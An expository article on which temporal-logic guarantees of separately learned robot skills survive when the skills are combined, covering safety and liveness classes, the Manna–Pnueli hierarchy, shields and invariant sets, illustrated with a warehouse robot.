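# Which Temporal Guarantees Survive When Learned Skills Are Combined

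## What a skill guarantees and what it means to combine skills

In robotics and reinforcement learning, a skill is a learned policy (a rule for choosing actions) together with the states it may start from and any condition for stopping. Reinforcement learning learns the policy by trial and error, from rewards. Some skills come with a temporal guarantee, which is a claim about behaviour over time, such as that the robot never enters a hazard or that it eventually reaches a goal. Long tasks are hard to learn in one piece, so engineers often train skills separately and then combine them. The guarantees may not hold once the skills are combined, and two skills that each work perfectly can even form a controller that fails every time. Whether a guarantee still holds depends on the kind of guarantee, how the skills are combined and the environment.

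### Traces and temporal operators

The standard model of such an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over the next state for every state and action. A policy chooses an action based on the history so far. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) allows that choice to be random and to depend on the entire history. A policy is memoryless if its choice depends only on the current state. One run of a policy produces a trace, which is an infinite sequence of states. If the run finishes, its last state repeats forever.

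In a simple example, a warehouse robot starts in a hall, and every move it makes succeeds. A shelf, *a*, stands at the far end of a clear aisle, and a shortcut to it crosses a spill, *h*. The robot can travel both routes in either direction. On the other side of the hall, a door that opens only from the hall side leads to a loading dock, *b*. The robot can also wait where it is. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) uses a similar example, in which a warehouse agent must eventually deliver a package while always avoiding collisions.

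Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in 1977, provides a notation for such requirements. Its formulas start from simple facts about a state, such as *a* for "the robot is at the shelf", and join them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). Four temporal operators carry the reference to time:

- G, "always": G ¬*h* means that the robot is never in the spill.
- F, "eventually": F *a* means that the robot is at the shelf now or at some later moment.
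- X, "next": X *a* means that the robot is at the shelf one step from now.
- U, "until": (¬*b*) U *a* means that the robot reaches the shelf at some point and keeps away from the dock until then.

The trace hall, aisle, *a*, aisle, hall, *b*, *b*, *b*, … satisfies all of these except X *a*. It also satisfies F(*a* ∧ F *b*), which requires the shelf first and the dock afterwards, whereas F *a* ∧ F *b* allows either order.

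### The four parts of a guarantee

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) surveys ways of verifying learned robot controllers and expresses their guarantees in one form. From every start state in a set *I*, the policy π, operating in an environment *E*, produces only traces that satisfy a formula φ. A component guarantee thus has four parts, (π, *I*, *E*, φ). When chance plays a role, the guarantee may weaken to a stated probability that a trace satisfies φ. When φ concerns measured quantities, the guarantee may also require it to hold by some margin.

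A change in any of the four can invalidate the guarantee. Let π_a be a skill that drives to the shelf by the clear aisle and waits there. It satisfies F *a* from the hall. If the dock is added to *I*, the guarantee is false, because no policy can bring the robot back through the door. The environment is easier to overlook, because the guarantee is about a model of it. In Delgrange's warehouse, an agent trained on the main corridor may discover a shortcut that its learned model predicts is safe, even though the shortcut is used by forklifts that never appeared in the training data.

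Training by itself establishes no guarantee, but a proof about the finished policy can. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the policy can reach from *I*, and if that set does not touch the hazard, the policy never enters it. Another kind of proof uses a barrier function, which assigns each state a number such that a run starting below zero never rises above it. The states below zero then form an invariant set, which the skill never leaves once inside. Manganaris and colleagues note that methods that propagate sets of states need accurate, deterministic models and have mostly worked on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. They also note that a neural network can learn a barrier function, but training checks its conditions on only finitely many traces, so a separate solver has to confirm them over the whole state space.

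A shield instead restricts the policy from outside. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed deriving a shield from a temporal-logic specification. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), describes the computation as a game between the agent and its environment. The algorithm first marks the unsafe states as dangerous. It then repeatedly adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a dangerous state, until there are no more to add. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to stay inside it. The guarantee covers any policy behind the shield, but only relative to the model of the world used to compute the shield.

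Statistical tests require less of the model but give a weaker guarantee. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) calls a region of inputs (δ, ρ)-safe if, with probability at least δ over the verifier's random choices, unsafe inputs make up at most a fraction ρ of the region's volume. A shield takes over outside the region. Because ρ doesn't account for how often the robot visits each part of the region, a preceding skill that happens to steer the robot into the unsafe part can make the failure rate much higher than ρ.

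Some techniques provide no guarantee. Run-time monitoring detects errors during operation, and falsification searches for a violating run but proves nothing when it finds none. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) uses a safety score, a learned estimate of the probability that a skill will finish without a violation. The score reduced violations considerably in grid-world tests. Such an estimate is useful for choosing between skills, but it cannot be used to prove anything about their combination.

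### Five ways of combining

"Combining skills" can refer to quite different operations, and the difference lies in which traces the result can produce.

In the simplest case, one policy satisfies two properties, and no new policy is built. Let Tr(π) be the set of traces that π can produce from *I* in *E*, and let L(φ) be the set of traces that satisfy φ. If Tr(π) lies inside both L(φ₁) and L(φ₂), it lies inside their intersection, which is L(φ₁ ∧ φ₂). For example, the skill π_a reaches the shelf and avoids the spill, so it satisfies F *a* ∧ G ¬*h*. This argument works for every pair of LTL formulas, but it needs a correction for probability thresholds.

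Intersecting action filters is the natural way to combine shields. An action filter lists the allowed actions in each state and leaves the choice among them open, and the intersection keeps only the actions on both lists. If the lists have no action in common in some state, the robot has no permitted action there. This happens in the hall, for example, if one filter allows only the move towards the shelf and the other allows only the move through the dock door. Heck and colleagues also caution that filtering actions one at a time is enough to ensure that something never happens, but not to keep its probability below a threshold.

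Most work on learned skills combines them by switching from one to another. Ascari and colleagues use the options framework, in which a skill has a set of start states, a policy and a stopping condition, and a higher-level policy picks the next skill when the last one ends. Manganaris and colleagues describe systems that translate a formula into an automaton, a machine whose states record progress on the task, then train a separate policy for each transition between states and search for a path through the automaton. Some systems switch before a skill has finished. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) abandons a subgoal after a time limit, since in general nobody can tell beforehand whether it is achievable in the environment.

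A switched run is the beginning of one skill's trace followed by a trace of a second skill. The second skill starts in the state where the first stops, called the handoff state. Neither skill's guarantee covers this run by itself. The first skill's guarantee applies only to runs in which that skill keeps control, and the second's applies only if the handoff state is one of its start states. Even if it is, the second skill may undo what the first achieved. *VaDar* (2026) reports a simulated kitchen robot that put a kettle in its place, completing that subgoal, and then knocked it off the counter while trying to set down a mug.

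Choosing one policy at the start and keeping to it avoids all of this. Each trace of the combination is then a trace of one component, so if the first skill guarantees φ₁ and the second φ₂ from the same start states, the result satisfies φ₁ ∨ φ₂. This can fail if the controller switches between skills along the way. Suppose π_b drives to the dock from anywhere on the floor, and a controller alternates between π_a and π_b at every step. π_a moves the robot from the hall into the aisle, and π_b moves it back into the hall. The robot repeats this forever and satisfies neither F *a* nor F *b*, although each skill on its own guarantees one of them.

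Finally, two policies can run side by side with separate controls. For example, one can drive the wheels while the other operates a warning lamp. The combined controller issues both policies' outputs at every step. *Specification Decomposition for Reactive Synthesis* (2021) proves that this controller satisfies both specifications when each concerns only its own policy's variables. Removing everything outside the first specification from the joint trace leaves a trace of the first policy, which satisfies that specification. The same holds for the second policy. The proof no longer applies if both policies send commands to the same wheels.

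### Closure and preservation

A class of formulas is closed under "and" if the conjunction of any two members is also a member. Closure is a fact about sets of traces and doesn't depend on any policy or environment. It rests on the identity that the traces satisfying a conjunction are those that satisfy every conjunct. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) states this identity for a version of LTL over finite traces.

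Preservation is a fact about policies in an environment. Given (π₁, *I*, *E*, φ₁) and (π₂, *I*, *E*, φ₂), is there a policy π, ideally built from π₁ and π₂, for which (π, *I*, *E*, φ₁ ∧ φ₂) holds? The set-inclusion argument for a single policy does not apply here, because the premises concern two different sets, Tr(π₁) and Tr(π₂).

Adding a second one-way door to the warehouse, between the hall and the shelf side, separates the two questions. A robot that has left for the shelf then cannot come back. Both F *a* and F *b* are co-safety properties, which means that every trace satisfying one of them has a finite prefix that already guarantees satisfaction. Their conjunction is also a co-safety property, because once the robot has been to both places, nothing that happens later can change that. The two formulas are logically compatible, since the sequence hall, *a*, *b*, *b*, *b*, … satisfies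 both. Each still has a perfect skill from the hall, π_a for the shelf and π_b for the dock.

Yet no policy achieves both, so preservation fails even though closure holds. A robot that starts in the hall either waits there forever, or leaves for the shelf side or the dock and stays there. None of these traces contains both *a* and *b*. A policy can only distribute probability among them, so memory and randomness do not help, and the probabilities of reaching *a* and of reaching *b* add up to at most 1.

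Conversely, a policy can satisfy a conjunction that falls outside the classes of its parts. G ¬*h* is a safety property, meaning that every violation shows in some finite part of the trace, and F *a* is a co-safety property. Their conjunction is not a safety property, because a robot that waits in the hall forever violates it, but the violation never becomes certain at any finite time. It is not a co-safety property either, because a robot that has reached the shelf may still drive into the spill. π_a nevertheless satisfies the conjunction because it satisfies both parts.

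A strategy that enforces a conjunction against every behaviour of the environment also enforces each conjunct. Li and colleagues use this to prove that if no strategy can enforce one of the conjuncts, none can enforce the conjunction. When every conjunct has a winning strategy, the conjunction may still have none, so their algorithm must compose the partial results to determine whether one exists.

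*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a grid world with the same structure as the two-door floor. It has two rooms, one with a blue and a red square and the other with a blue and a green square, and the doors lock behind the agent. The agent can therefore satisfy "eventually red" or "eventually green", but not both. The experiment tested sequences instead. Each episode required either blue and then red or blue and then green, with equal probability, and both tasks have a solution. A policy that learned "go to blue" without regard to what came next succeeded in only 50% of tasks, while one that took the whole remaining formula into account earned the maximum reward. The 50% comes from the layout of a toy problem and does not estimate how often real skills fail. The case does establish a second kind of failure, in which a suitable policy exists but combining the separately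 trained skills does not produce it. The same mistake is possible on the original one-door floor. The robot achieves both goals if it goes to the shelf first and the dock second, but going to the dock first leaves it at a dead end, a state from which it can no longer reach a goal it still needs. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) cites four later systems, from 2022 to 2025, that complete subtasks one by one, and warns that this approach can still produce such short-sighted solutions.

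Some published results combine learned skills logically and exactly, which is compatible with all this because "and" has a different meaning there. In the Boolean Task Algebra (Nangue Tasse et al., 2020), a task is a set of desirable end states, and the agent combines tasks by operating on value functions, its learned predictions of future reward. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that in deterministic environments this amounts to ordinary operations on the sets of goals, with "and" as intersection. For the warehouse, that gives F(*a* ∧ *b*), which requires a single place that is both shelf and dock, and no such place exists. The exactness result therefore does not apply to F *a* ∧ F *b*. It also depends on deterministic moves. The paper gives a counterexample with random transitions in which different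 sets of goals can each require their own optimal policy, so the number of policies may grow exponentially with the number of goals.

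## Safety, liveness and the finer classes under "and", "or" and "not"

For questions of closure, a property is any set of traces. "And" means intersection, "or" means union and "not" means complement.

### Two definitions and a topology

Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction between safety and liveness in 1977. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, worked with these exact definitions:

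- *Q* is a safety property if every trace outside *Q* has a finite prefix that no continuation can bring back into *Q*.
- *Q* is a liveness property, or live, if every finite sequence of states has a continuation that makes it a trace in *Q*.

G ¬*h* is a safety property, because once the robot has entered the spill, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. F *a* is a liveness property, because any finite sequence of states can be followed by a visit to the shelf. This is true even though a robot that has gone through the one-way door to the dock cannot return to the shelf, because the definition of liveness covers all sequences of states, including those that are impossible in the warehouse.

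Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. One example is (¬*b*) U *a*, which requires the robot to reach the shelf without visiting the dock first. It is not live, because once the robot has visited the dock first, no continuation can satisfy it. Like G ¬*h* ∧ F *a*, it is not a safety property either, because a robot that waits in the hall forever violates it even though every prefix of that trace has a continuation that satisfies it. The set of all traces is the only property that is both safe and live. A safety property excludes a trace only if some prefix of that trace has no continuation in the property, and liveness guarantees that every prefix has one.

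Alpern and Schneider credit Gordon Plotkin with a topological reading of the two definitions. Two traces are close if they share a long prefix. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) sets the distance between two different traces at 2⁻ʲ, where *j* is the length of their longest common prefix. A sequence of traces converges to a limit if it agrees with the limit on longer and longer prefixes. For example, the traces in which the robot waits *n* steps in the hall and then stays at the dock converge, as *n* grows, to the trace in which it waits in the hall forever.

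The closure cl(*Q*) consists of all limits of traces in *Q*, which are exactly the traces whose every prefix has a continuation in *Q*. Safety properties are the closed sets, which equal their closure, and liveness properties are the dense sets, whose closure contains every trace. The closure cl(*Q*) is the smallest safety property containing *Q*. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) still uses these definitions of safety and liveness.

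The closure also yields Alpern and Schneider's first theorem, that every property *Q* is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property is cl(*Q*), and the liveness property, *L*, consists of *Q* and every trace outside cl(*Q*). *L* is live because every finite sequence has a continuation in it. If a sequence has a continuation in *Q*, that continuation is also in *L*. If it has none, all its continuations lie outside cl(*Q*) and are therefore in *L*. The intersection of cl(*Q*) and *L* is *Q*, because *L* adds to *Q* only traces outside cl(*Q*).

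*Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) turned this into a procedure on deterministic Büchi automata. Such an automaton reads a trace one state at a time and has at most one move for each. It accepts the trace if it passes through its accepting states infinitely often, and rejects the trace if it ever lacks a move.

Two machine states are enough for (¬*b*) U *a*. "Waiting" loops until the robot reaches the shelf, then moves to "done", and it has no move for the dock. "Done" is accepting and loops forever. To get the safety part, the procedure deletes every state that cannot lead to an accepting one and makes the rest accepting. Here it deletes neither state, but "waiting" becomes accepting, so the machine now also accepts a robot that waits forever. The safety part is therefore "no dock before the shelf". To get the liveness part, the procedure instead sends every missing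 move in the original machine to a new accepting state that the machine never leaves. This gives F(*a* ∨ *b*), since the machine now rejects only a robot that visits neither place. F *a* would also work as the liveness part, so the split isn't unique.

### Safety and liveness under the three operators

Safety is closed under "and". A trace that violates φ₁ ∧ φ₂ violates at least one of the two, so it has a finite prefix after which that property can no longer hold. No continuation of that prefix can satisfy the conjunction either. The same argument works for any number of conjuncts, finite or infinite.

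Safety is also closed under "or", but only for finitely many disjuncts. A trace that violates φ₁ ∨ φ₂ violates both, so it has a fatal prefix for each, and the longer prefix is fatal for both. With infinitely many disjuncts, there may be no longest prefix. For each *n*, "the robot is at the dock at every moment from *n* on" is a safety property. The disjunction over all *n* is FG *b*, "eventually always at the dock", which is not a safety property. A robot that waits in the hall forever violates it, yet at every moment the robot could still go to the dock and stay there.

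Even the finite case depends on judging one trace at a time. *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) also considers properties of the whole tree of a system's possible runs. Some of these guarantee that at least one run exists in which nothing bad happens. The closure operator for this kind of safety does not distribute over unions, so the "or" of two such properties may fall outside the class. Properties of the tree can still be split into a safety part and a liveness part. *Higher-Dimensional Automata in Geometric Logic* (2026) recovers this split in an even more abstract setting.

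Liveness is closed under "or", because a continuation that satisfies one disjunct also satisfies the disjunction. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) points out that only one disjunct has to be live.

Joining two liveness properties with "and" may not give a liveness property. FG *a* requires the robot to eventually stay at the shelf forever, and FG ¬*a* requires it to eventually leave the shelf for good. Both are live, since either ending can follow any finite sequence, but no trace satisfies both. Dense sets of numbers can conflict in the same way. *Stochastic Timed Automata* (2014) recalls that the rationals and their complement, the irrationals, are both dense in the real line, and these two sets have no element in common.

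Neither safety nor liveness is closed under "not". G ¬*h* is a safety property, but its complement F *h* is not, because *h* could still occur after any finite run. F *a* is a liveness property, but its complement G ¬*a* is not, because no continuation can satisfy it once the robot has visited the shelf. The complement of a liveness property is occasionally also a liveness property, as with FG *a* and its complement GF ¬*a*, "away from the shelf infinitely often".

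### Every property is the "and" of two live ones

Joining two liveness properties with "and" need not give a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved in their second theorem that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, as long as there are at least two states. Plotkin had already shown this for properties expressible in temporal logic.

The proof picks two different states, here the shelf and the dock. FG *a* and FG *b* are both live, and they have no trace in common because the robot cannot end up in both places. Now take any property *Q* and form *Q* ∨ FG *a* and *Q* ∨ FG *b*. Each is live because it contains a live property. Their intersection is

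(*Q* ∨ FG *a*) ∧ (*Q* ∨ FG *b*) = *Q* ∨ (FG *a* ∧ FG *b*) = *Q*.

With *Q* = G ¬*h*, the two live properties are "avoid the spill, or end up at the shelf for good" and "avoid the spill, or end up at the dock for good". A robot that has driven through the spill can still satisfy either one but not both, so together they forbid the spill. We can therefore infer nothing about the conjunction of two requirements from the fact that both are live; it may be a pure prohibition or even impossible to satisfy.

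Alpern and Schneider report in a footnote that Plotkin was unhappy with their definition of liveness because liveness is not closed under intersection. They defend it by arguing that no definition could be more permissive. A property that fails it has some finite prefix that no continuation can repair, so the property prohibits that prefix and is partly a safety property.

They also discuss two stricter definitions and reject both as too narrow. Absolute liveness, which Sistla proposed, requires that any trace in the property stay in it when any finite sequence is put in front. This excludes "every order leads to a delivery", because a trace without orders satisfies that property but stops satisfying it when a single order is put in front. Uniform liveness requires one continuation that satisfies the property after every finite sequence. This excludes a rule under which the robot's starting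 place decides whether it must eventually stay at the dock for good or stay away for good. Neither definition would have satisfied Plotkin, because FG *a* and FG ¬*a* meet both and still contradict each other.

Dederichs and Weber (1990) raised a different objection, that a liveness property joined to a safety property can rule out finite behaviour the safety property allows. On the one-door floor, "a robot at the dock stays there" is a safety property. It allows the robot to go to the dock first, but its conjunction with F *a* doesn't. In *Preserving Liveness*, Abadi, Alpern and colleagues (1991) agree that most reasonable specifications avoid this problem, and they call such specifications machine closed. But they think banning the others is neither desirable nor possible. Ordinary steps in a proof that one specification implements another, such as substituting concrete objects for abstract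 ones, can destroy machine closure. They think the difficulty comes from liveness itself, not from how it is defined.

### The Manna–Pnueli hierarchy

Manna and Pnueli classify properties differently, by how often a trace must have a good prefix. They start from a set Φ of finite sequences, the good ones, and build four properties from it:

- A(Φ): every prefix is in Φ. These are the safety properties.
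- E(Φ): at least one prefix is in Φ. These are the co-safety properties, which Manna and Pnueli call guarantee properties.
- R(Φ): infinitely many prefixes are in Φ. These are the recurrence properties.
- P(Φ): all but finitely many prefixes are in Φ. These are the persistence properties.

If Φ contains the sequences that end at the shelf, the four properties are G *a*, F *a*, GF *a* and FG *a*. If Φ instead contains the sequences that leave no order outstanding, the recurrence property is "every order is eventually followed by a delivery".

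"Not" swaps safety with co-safety and recurrence with persistence. If ¬Φ is the set of finite sequences outside Φ, then some prefix of a trace is in ¬Φ exactly when not all its prefixes are in Φ, so the complement of A(Φ) is E(¬Φ). All but finitely many prefixes are in ¬Φ exactly when only finitely many are in Φ, so the complement of R(Φ) is P(¬Φ). In LTL, ¬G ¬*h* is equivalent to F *h*, and ¬GF *a* is equivalent to FG ¬*a*.

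All four classes are closed under "and" and "or". The proofs find, for each combination, a new set of good prefixes.

**Co-safety.** For "or", the union of the two sets works because E(Φ₁) ∪ E(Φ₂) = E(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂). For "and", the set consists of the finite sequences that have a prefix in Φ₁ and a prefix in Φ₂, counting each sequence as a prefix of itself. With F *a* ∧ F *b*, such a sequence appears as soon as the robot has visited both the shelf and the dock. The intersection of Φ₁ and Φ₂ would be wrong here, because the formula does not require the robot to be in both places at once.

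Safety properties are closed under "and" and "or". For "and", A(Φ₁) ∩ A(Φ₂) = A(Φ₁ ∩ Φ₂). For "or", A(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) can allow too many traces, since G(*a* ∨ *b*) lets the robot alternate between the two places and G *a* ∨ G *b* does not. Instead, A(Φ₁) ∪ A(Φ₂) = A(Φ), where Φ contains the finite sequences whose prefixes all lie in Φ₁ and those whose prefixes all lie in Φ₂. If every prefix of a trace is in Φ, infinitely many of them are of the same kind, say with all their own prefixes in Φ₁. These are arbitrarily long, so every prefix of the trace is in Φ₁.

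**Recurrence.** For "or", R(Φ₁) ∪ R(Φ₂) = R(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂), since a trace with infinitely many prefixes in the union has infinitely many in at least one of the two sets. "And" is harder because a single set of prefixes must capture both conditions. For example, GF *a* ∧ GF *b* requires infinitely many visits to each of two places.

Manna and Pnueli solve this with the minimal extension, minex(Φ₁, Φ₂). It contains each sequence in Φ₂ that has a shorter prefix in Φ₁ and no prefix of intermediate length in Φ₂. For the shelf and the dock, it picks out the first arrival at the dock after each visit to the shelf. Suppose a trace begins *a a b b a b*. The prefixes of length 1, 2 and 5 end at the shelf, and those of length 3, 4 and 6 end at the dock. The minimal extension contains the prefixes of length 3 and 6. It leaves out the prefix of length 4 because the one of length 3 comes between it and both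 earlier visits to the shelf.

The claim is that R(Φ₁) ∩ R(Φ₂) = R(minex(Φ₁, Φ₂)). Suppose first that a trace has infinitely many prefixes in each of Φ₁ and Φ₂. For every prefix in Φ₁, the next longer prefix in Φ₂ is in minex(Φ₁, Φ₂). Since the prefixes in Φ₁ become arbitrarily long, this gives infinitely many prefixes in minex(Φ₁, Φ₂).

For the converse, suppose a trace has infinitely many prefixes in the minimal extension. Each is in Φ₂ and has an earlier prefix in Φ₁ with nothing from Φ₂ in between. No two can share the same earlier prefix, because the shorter of the two would then lie between that prefix and the longer one. The trace therefore has infinitely many prefixes in Φ₁ too.

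The two sets may overlap. Manna and Pnueli's example uses a trace that repeats one state. The good prefixes are those whose length is a multiple of three for one set, and those of even length for the other. Taking the next even length after each multiple of three gives 4, 8, 10, 14, 16 and so on. Length 6 belongs to both sets but is missing from this sequence, which is still infinite.

**Persistence** properties are closed under both "and" and "or". For "and", P(Φ₁) ∩ P(Φ₂) = P(Φ₁ ∩ Φ₂), because both conditions hold from the later of the two starting moments on. For "or", the complement of P(Φ₁) ∪ P(Φ₂) is R(¬Φ₁) ∩ R(¬Φ₂). The minimal extension turns this intersection into one recurrence property, whose complement is a persistence property.

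In topological terms, the co-safety properties are the open sets, the complements of the closed ones. The recurrence properties are the countable intersections of open sets. For example, GF *a* is the intersection, over all *k*, of the co-safety properties "at least *k* visits to the shelf". The persistence properties are the countable unions of closed sets, as in the earlier construction of FG *b*. The conjunction of countably many recurrence properties is therefore a recurrence property, and the disjunction of countably many persistence properties is a persistence property.

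Recurrence and persistence each contain both safety and co-safety. For example, every co-safety property is a recurrence property, because a trace has a good prefix exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes begin with one. The containment is strict, since no finite prefix can guarantee or rule out GF *a*.

Two compound classes complete the hierarchy. Obligation properties are the finite Boolean combinations of safety and co-safety properties. An example is G ¬*h* ∧ F *a*, which is neither a safety nor a co-safety property. Reactivity properties are the finite Boolean combinations of recurrence and persistence properties. An example is GF *r* → GF *a*, which means that if requests *r* keep coming forever, the robot keeps visiting the shelf. Both classes are closed under "and", "or" and "not" by construction. A property is an obligation exactly when it is both a recurrence and a persistence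 property.

The simplest obligations, however, are single clauses of the form "safety or co-safety", and these are closed under "or" but not under "and". Manna and Pnueli report that each additional clause makes new properties expressible, so the obligation class contains an infinite hierarchy of smaller classes.

### When a conjunction of live properties is live

GF *a* and GF *b* are both live, and their conjunction is a recurrence property. Yet Alpern and Schneider's result doesn't guarantee that the conjunction is live, or even satisfiable. The two classifications don't conflict, because they use different criteria. Manna and Pnueli call them orthogonal in a sense, since each of their classes other than safety includes live properties. Every property in such a class is the intersection of a safety property and a live property from the same class.

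The conjunction of a live co-safety property φ₁ with any live property φ₂ is live. Since φ₁ is live, any finite sequence has a continuation that satisfies it. Since φ₁ is also a co-safety property, it is guaranteed after finitely many steps of that continuation, whatever follows. Since φ₂ is live, the sequence up to that point can then be extended to satisfy φ₂ as well. Two live co-safety properties therefore have a live conjunction, and so do F *a* and FG *b*, although FG *b* is not a co-safety property.

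Any finite sequence can be extended to a trace that satisfies two live recurrence properties, R(Φ₁) and R(Φ₂), by alternating between them infinitely often. From the finite sequence, we follow a continuation that satisfies R(Φ₁) until a new prefix in Φ₁ appears, then switch to one that satisfies R(Φ₂) until a new prefix in Φ₂ appears, and repeat. A suitable continuation exists at every switch because both properties are live. The resulting trace has infinitely many prefixes in Φ₁ and infinitely many in Φ₂.

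This is a special case of Baire's theorem, by which the intersection of countably many dense open sets in a complete metric space is dense. The space of traces is complete, so even countably many live recurrence properties have a live conjunction. Alpern and Schneider's second theorem therefore could not have used recurrence properties alone, because G ¬*h* is not live and so is not the conjunction of two live recurrence properties.

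The argument fails for persistence properties when it switches from one property to the other. A trace satisfies FG *a* only if *a* always holds from some moment on, and each switch to FG ¬*a* interrupts this. One persistence property is enough to cause the failure, since GF *a* and FG ¬*a* are both live but contradict each other. Some pairs of live persistence properties, such as FG *a* and FG(*a* ∨ *b*), have a live conjunction, but membership in the class does not guarantee it.

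Völzer, Varacca and Kindler (2005), in *Defining Fairness*, later identified classes of the kind Plotkin wanted. A fairness property is an assumption that rules out unreasonable schedules, such as one where an action is always available but never happens. Their class of fairness properties is closed under union and countable intersection, and is in a sense the largest such class. They also characterise a class of "constructive" liveness properties that is closed under the same operations.

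Topologically, fairness properties are the "large" sets, meaning those that contain a countable intersection of dense open sets. The class is closed under "and" and includes GF *a*, but it excludes FG *a*, so it rules out ordinary goals such as "eventually stay at the shelf".

The switching argument assumes that one can switch freely between continuations, but a robot on a floor with one-way doors cannot always do so. The later sections on goals and persistent conditions deal with policies.

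### Sequence

"First φ₁, then φ₂" behaves differently from the Boolean operators. Each of its traces is a finite beginning from some set *W* followed by a trace from a property *Q*. The beginning may have any length that *W* allows.

G *a* and G *b* are both safety properties, but their sequence, "*a* for a finite time, then *b* for ever", is not. It contains *a b b b …*, *a a b b …*, *a a a b …* and so on, but not their limit, *a a a a …*. Manna and Pnueli calculate that the closure adds only this trace. If a robot stayed in *a* forever, a monitor could never detect a definite violation.

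*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) illustrates the split into safety and liveness with a property of the same shape, finitely many 0s followed by 1s forever. The safety part forbids a 0 after a 1, and the liveness part requires, among other things, that a 1 eventually comes. The sequence therefore requires the first stage to end eventually, which neither of its components required.

The sequence becomes a safety property again if the first stage is allowed to last forever, which adds the missing limit, or if it has a deadline. If the first stage lasts at most *N* steps, the sequence is a disjunction of finitely many safety properties, one for each possible switching time, and safety is closed under finite "or". Without a deadline the disjunction is infinite, and safety is not closed under infinite "or".

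Treating a sequence as one large "or" over switching times also settles the other classes. Co-safety and persistence are closed under sequence because open sets and countable unions of closed sets are both closed under countable unions. Recurrence and obligation are not closed, because an arbitrary finite beginning followed by G *b* is FG *b*, which belongs to neither class. Reactivity is closed as long as finite automata can recognise both parts, because they can then recognise the sequence too, and every property they can recognise is a reactivity property. A sequence can fail to be live even when its second part is live. For example, no finite beginning that starts outside the hall can be extended to satisfy "start in the hall, then eventually reach the shelf", although F *a* is live.

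In the table, "yes" means the result always stays in the class. A deadline is a fixed limit on the length of the first stage.

| Class | Example | "And" | "Or" | "Not" | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | G ¬*h* | Yes, any number | Yes, finitely many | No, gives co-safety | Only with a deadline |
| Co-safety | F *a* | Yes, finitely many | Yes, any number | No, gives safety | Yes |
| Recurrence | GF *a* | Yes, countably many | Yes, finitely many | No, gives persistence | Only with a deadline |
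| Persistence | FG *a* | Yes, finitely many | Yes, countably many | No, gives recurrence | Yes |
| Obligation | G ¬*h* ∧ F *a* | Yes, finitely many | Yes, finitely many | Yes | Only with a deadline |
| Reactivity | GF *r* → GF *a* | Yes, finitely many | Yes, finitely many | Yes | Yes, if finite automata recognise both parts |
| Liveness | F *a*, FG *a* | No | Yes, any number | No | No |
| Live co-safety | F *a* | Yes, finitely many | Yes, any number | No | No, may lose liveness |
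| Live recurrence | GF *a* | Yes, countably many | Yes, finitely many | No | No |
| Live persistence | FG *a* | No, may lose liveness | Yes, countably many | No | No, may lose liveness |

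## Combining guarantees that something never happens

The guarantee G ¬*h*, "never enter *h*", covers an infinite trace, but proving it only requires checking one step at a time. If every step from a safe state leads to another safe state, a robot that starts in a safe state stays safe forever. Such guarantees therefore survive switching between skills under simple conditions. They are harder to preserve when they depend on the past or when the skills avoid different hazards.

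### Switching between skills

A set of states *K* is an invariant set for a skill if every action the skill may choose in a state of *K* leads only to states in *K*. If the skill starts in *K* and *K* contains no hazard state, then by induction the whole trace stays in *K* and avoids the hazard.

If several skills have the same invariant set *K*, a controller that starts in *K* can switch between them at any moment and in any order without leaving *K*. The proof is the same induction. Whichever skill has control keeps the next state in *K*, and so does any skill that takes over from there. The proof doesn't depend on why the controller switches, so it can even switch at random. In the warehouse, the hall, the clear aisle, the shelf and the dock form an invariant set for both π_a and π_b, provided π_b also avoids the shortcut. A controller that alternates between the two at every step never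 enters the spill, though it may reach neither the shelf nor the dock.

If the skills have different invariant sets, the controller may switch to a skill only when the current state is in that skill's set. The state then always stays in the set of the active skill, because it starts there, no skill leaves its own set, and every switch follows this rule. Since none of the sets contains a hazard state, the trace avoids the hazard.

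Suppose the robot has a fast skill that brakes hard and a gentle skill that brakes softly to protect fragile loads. From full speed, the fast skill needs two metres to stop and the gentle skill needs five. A robot heading for the spill at full speed from three metres away is in the fast skill's invariant set but outside the gentle skill's. If the controller switches to the gentle skill there and leaves it in control, the robot slides into the spill. Switching back within the next metre would still prevent this, so the rule is sufficient for safety but not necessary.

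If π is memoryless, a component guarantee (π, *I*, *E*, G ¬*h*) implies an invariant set even if it doesn't come with one. This set consists of the states that π can reach from *I*. The skill never leaves it, and the guarantee means that it contains no hazard states. The skill can therefore take over in any state in this set, not only in its start states. If a skill has memory, the memory counts as part of the state, and the controller has to set it to a suitable value when it switches to that skill.

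A set is controlled invariant if, in each of its states, at least one action is certain to keep the robot inside. The union of two such sets is also controlled invariant, because every state in the union lies in one of the sets and can use that set's action. There is therefore a unique largest controlled invariant set, as *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) points out. A filter that allows exactly the actions certain to keep the robot inside this largest set gives every skill it is applied to the same invariant set. The controller can then switch freely between skills, even those that have no guarantee of their own.

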